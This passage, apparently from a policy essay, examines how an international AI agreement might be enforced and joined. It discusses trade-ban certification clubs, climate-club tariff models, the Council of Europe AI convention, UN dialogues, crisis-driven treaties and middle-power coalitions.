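Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to adopt the trade bans in order to be certified. Suppose that meeting the standards would cost a country's developers 12 per cent of their revenue, and that they earn 5 per cent in each of eight foreign markets. If two of these markets ban uncertified AI, the developers lose 10 per cent and their government stays outside. If a third market does the same, they lose 15 per cent and joining becomes worthwhile. The requirement means that every new member adds to this pressure,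 which it would not do if it kept importing uncertified AI.

The pressure also falls when a member leaves. In the example, if one of the three markets reopened, the loss would drop back to 10 per cent, giving the newest member a reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues concede that a key market's departure could set off such a cascade.

The plan has a more serious problem if the United States doesn't join. Companies use American models to write software, design products and answer customers, so a strict ban would cover a large part of what members import. Members would also have to do without the best AI themselves. If they exempted the United States to avoid this, the plan would mostly bind countries that have little frontier AI.

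Excluding China would also be difficult because several of its developers publish their models' weights, which customs officers can't stop people from downloading. The plan also leaves out systems that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

### How large would a trade penalty have to be?

Economists have studied trade penalties more closely in climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) models an agreement whose members keep the price of emitting carbon dioxide above a set minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Each of the model's 15 regions joins only if it gains by doing so.

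In one example, the minimum price is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The table shows its net benefit in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

As a member, the United States would gain 36.7 from its tariffs on outsiders. This gain would disappear if everyone joined, but the United States would still come out ahead, because joining costs 8.2 and avoids tariff losses of 15.6.

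No region joins the club without a tariff. With a target carbon price of $25, a 3 per cent tariff is enough to obtain all the possible gains from cooperation, and with a target of $50, a 5 per cent tariff obtains nearly all of them. At $100, the club mostly fails because cutting emissions is so expensive that most countries would rather pay the tariff, and a club with few members can't do much harm to outsiders. At medium tariffs, the global average carbon price is lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50.

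The same could happen with AI. A modest penalty might persuade a country to agree to report incidents or test models before release, but a club that demanded a halt to frontier training might achieve less than one that asked only for tests.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. This is doubtful for AI, since President Trump has already threatened tariffs on countries over their digital rules.

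The founding members also affect how much a club achieves. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that a climate club could deliver between 33 and 68 per cent of the best possible cut in emissions, depending on whether it begins with the EU alone, the EU and the United States, or both of them and China. Every country ends up complying in all three cases. Taxing imports for the carbon emitted in making them would deliver only 3.4 per cent. A restriction on AI products alone may have the same weakness, because it puts only a small part of an outsider's trade at risk.

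A climate club could also cut emissions substantially without the United States and China, because other countries produce more than half the world's carbon dioxide. Those other countries have only about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute and hardly any of its leading developers. An AI club without the United States and China would therefore have little AI activity of its own to restrain, and its value would depend almost entirely on whether it could change what those two countries did.

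A club can set lighter duties for countries that contribute less to the problem. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes giving low-emitting developing countries until 2055 to reach net zero, and allowing lower tariffs on those that stay outside the club or fall behind. The largest emitters would get neither concession. An AI club could similarly set lighter duties for countries without frontier developers. This would reduce safety only slightly, as long as those countries didn't become refuges for developers avoiding the rules.

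### What have states agreed without the leaders?

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation.

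The Paris statement calls for AI that is open, ethical, safe and accessible, but does not require its signatories to do anything. China accepted no restrictions by signing it, and a US signature would not have restricted either country. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of which states would accept an agreement that did restrict them.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It requires members to make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments have to assess and manage risks, and offer people a remedy when AI violates their rights. They must apply these duties to public authorities, but can choose other ways to deal with private companies. The convention exempts national defence and sets no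 limit on how capable an AI system may be.

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention in June 2026, after Albania signed. The EU had ratified it on 15 May. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed Canada, Israel and Japan as having signed but not ratified. The United States and Britain signed in 2024, but China hasn't. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

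The threshold is so low that no single state can block the convention. Like the ban on landmines, it can work without the leading powers because each government mostly protects its own population. For the same reason, it does little about dangerous training runs in a country that hasn't ratified it.

The United Nations has the widest membership. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Participants heard from a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose leaders deliberately made no policy recommendations. The dialogue creates no duties. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, according to Tanner and colleagues.

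In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most of the other groups put safety first. Many governments evidently worry more about having too little AI than about someone else building it too fast. They would have little reason to help enforce a treaty that restrained AI unless it also offered them access to AI's benefits.

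### Would a crisis make an agreement possible?

Wilkinson and colleagues believe better summits won't persuade the United States and China to accept binding limits on AI. They argue that a severe AI failure might, because a crisis draws attention, speeds up decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. The opportunity wouldn't last long, so governments should have agreements ready beforehand.

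They point to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before governments could agree to adopt it. For AI, the Chatham House paper recommends a treaty with a fixed core and optional parts that governments could match to the crisis. The treaty would rely on existing bodies for enforcement, and breaching an agreed "red line" would trigger steps such as reporting the threat. (No sudden disaster brought about the Kigali Amendment, so it supports the case for early drafting more than the case about crises.)

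The severity of a crisis doesn't determine how governments respond. The financial crisis of 2008 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and led Britain to improve its defences, but changed international rules very little. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet countries mostly responded separately and built few lasting institutions for the next pandemic.

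Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it meets four conditions: the harm is undeniable, it hits all the major powers about equally, experts in the affected field already have authority, and institutions already exist to coordinate a response. If a crisis had an independent 70 per cent chance of meeting each condition, it would have only a 24 per cent chance of meeting all four. Three cases can't establish that these are the right conditions, but they make it unsafe to assume that a disaster would bring governments together.

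The break-in at Hugging Face is a small test. Its cause was clear, but one company suffered most of the harm, and neither the United States nor China limited AI development afterwards.

A crisis could also make the race worse. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, Washington might decide it needed a larger lead, and Beijing might react the same way to an American accident. A failure that harmed both powers equally would be more likely to lead them to an agreement, but one bad enough to do so might be the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

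### Could middle powers form their own coalition?

Middle powers, states with large economies or important technology but no leading AI industry, could also organise before any crisis. Under one proposal, they would sign a treaty against developing superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing their AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, all members would jointly impose sanctions and eventually a full embargo. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence.

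The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population, and nobody would have to confront a superpower before then.

The EU and India would just meet both conditions, with about 21 per cent of output and 23 per cent of population. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have more than a quarter of world output but only about 9 per cent of the population, so rich allies couldn't bring the treaty into force without large developing countries. This requirement would give the coalition a better claim to speak for others, but it would also make some members necessary. If only the EU and India had joined, Washington could stop the treaty from taking effect by persuading either one to withdraw beforehand.

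The proposal relies on a tipping effect in which staying outside becomes more disadvantageous as more countries join, until each superpower realises that it could isolate the other by joining. But each middle power would face American pressure individually, and the first to give in might get the best terms. Heavy penalties for leaving could discourage countries from giving in, but might also discourage them from joining.

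Losing foreign markets might be a good reason for a government to slow down while superintelligence seems distant, but once it believes it is close to a decisive advantage, it may accept almost any temporary loss. A threat of force against a nuclear-armed superpower would be no more credible than it was in the draft treaty founded by the United States and China.

The research group Forethought recommends almost the opposite strategy. It expects that, by default, American companies will develop superintelligence and leave the middle powers far behind. It therefore suggests that democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help the United States compete with China, and use America's need for that help as leverage. This fits more easily with their security alliances. It might win them a share of the benefits, but it would speed up American AI development unless they also asked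 for safety measures in return.

Many middle powers already seem closer to this second strategy. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that anxiety about access to frontier AI has made these countries less keen on strict rules. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 34 other countries joined the United States in endorsing a pro-growth approach to AI. A coalition against superintelligence would need many of the same governments to change their position.

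### How many states should write the rules?

A small group can usually act faster. UN members promised a dialogue on AI in September 2024 and held the first session 22 months later, long enough for the world's AI compute to grow about ninefold at the recent rate. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits the number of parties in charge so that they can act quickly. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. The Netherlands might get a seat because of ASML, its chip-equipment maker, but a poor country that AI could seriously harm might not.

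Countries sometimes comply with rules they were excluded from making. After the 2008 financial crisis, rich economies wrote most of the new financial rules, and developing countries had little say even though the crisis had hurt them too. Most major financial centres follow Basel III anyway. Banks have a strong reason to comply because they need to do business with the countries that made the rules.

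A country left out of an AI agreement might profit from hosting developers who wanted to avoid the rules. More countries could do this as the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell, so the agreement's founders would increasingly need the cooperation of governments they hadn't consulted.

Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a few countries while wider negotiations continue. The founders would lose less time, and other countries might be more willing to compromise if they knew the founders might go ahead without them. The organisation's board would include countries with and without frontier developers.

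This still lets the founders choose the first rules, which they might design to protect their own lead. But they could commit to renegotiating the main limits once membership reached a certain size. Countries that joined later could then change the rules as well as accept or refuse them.
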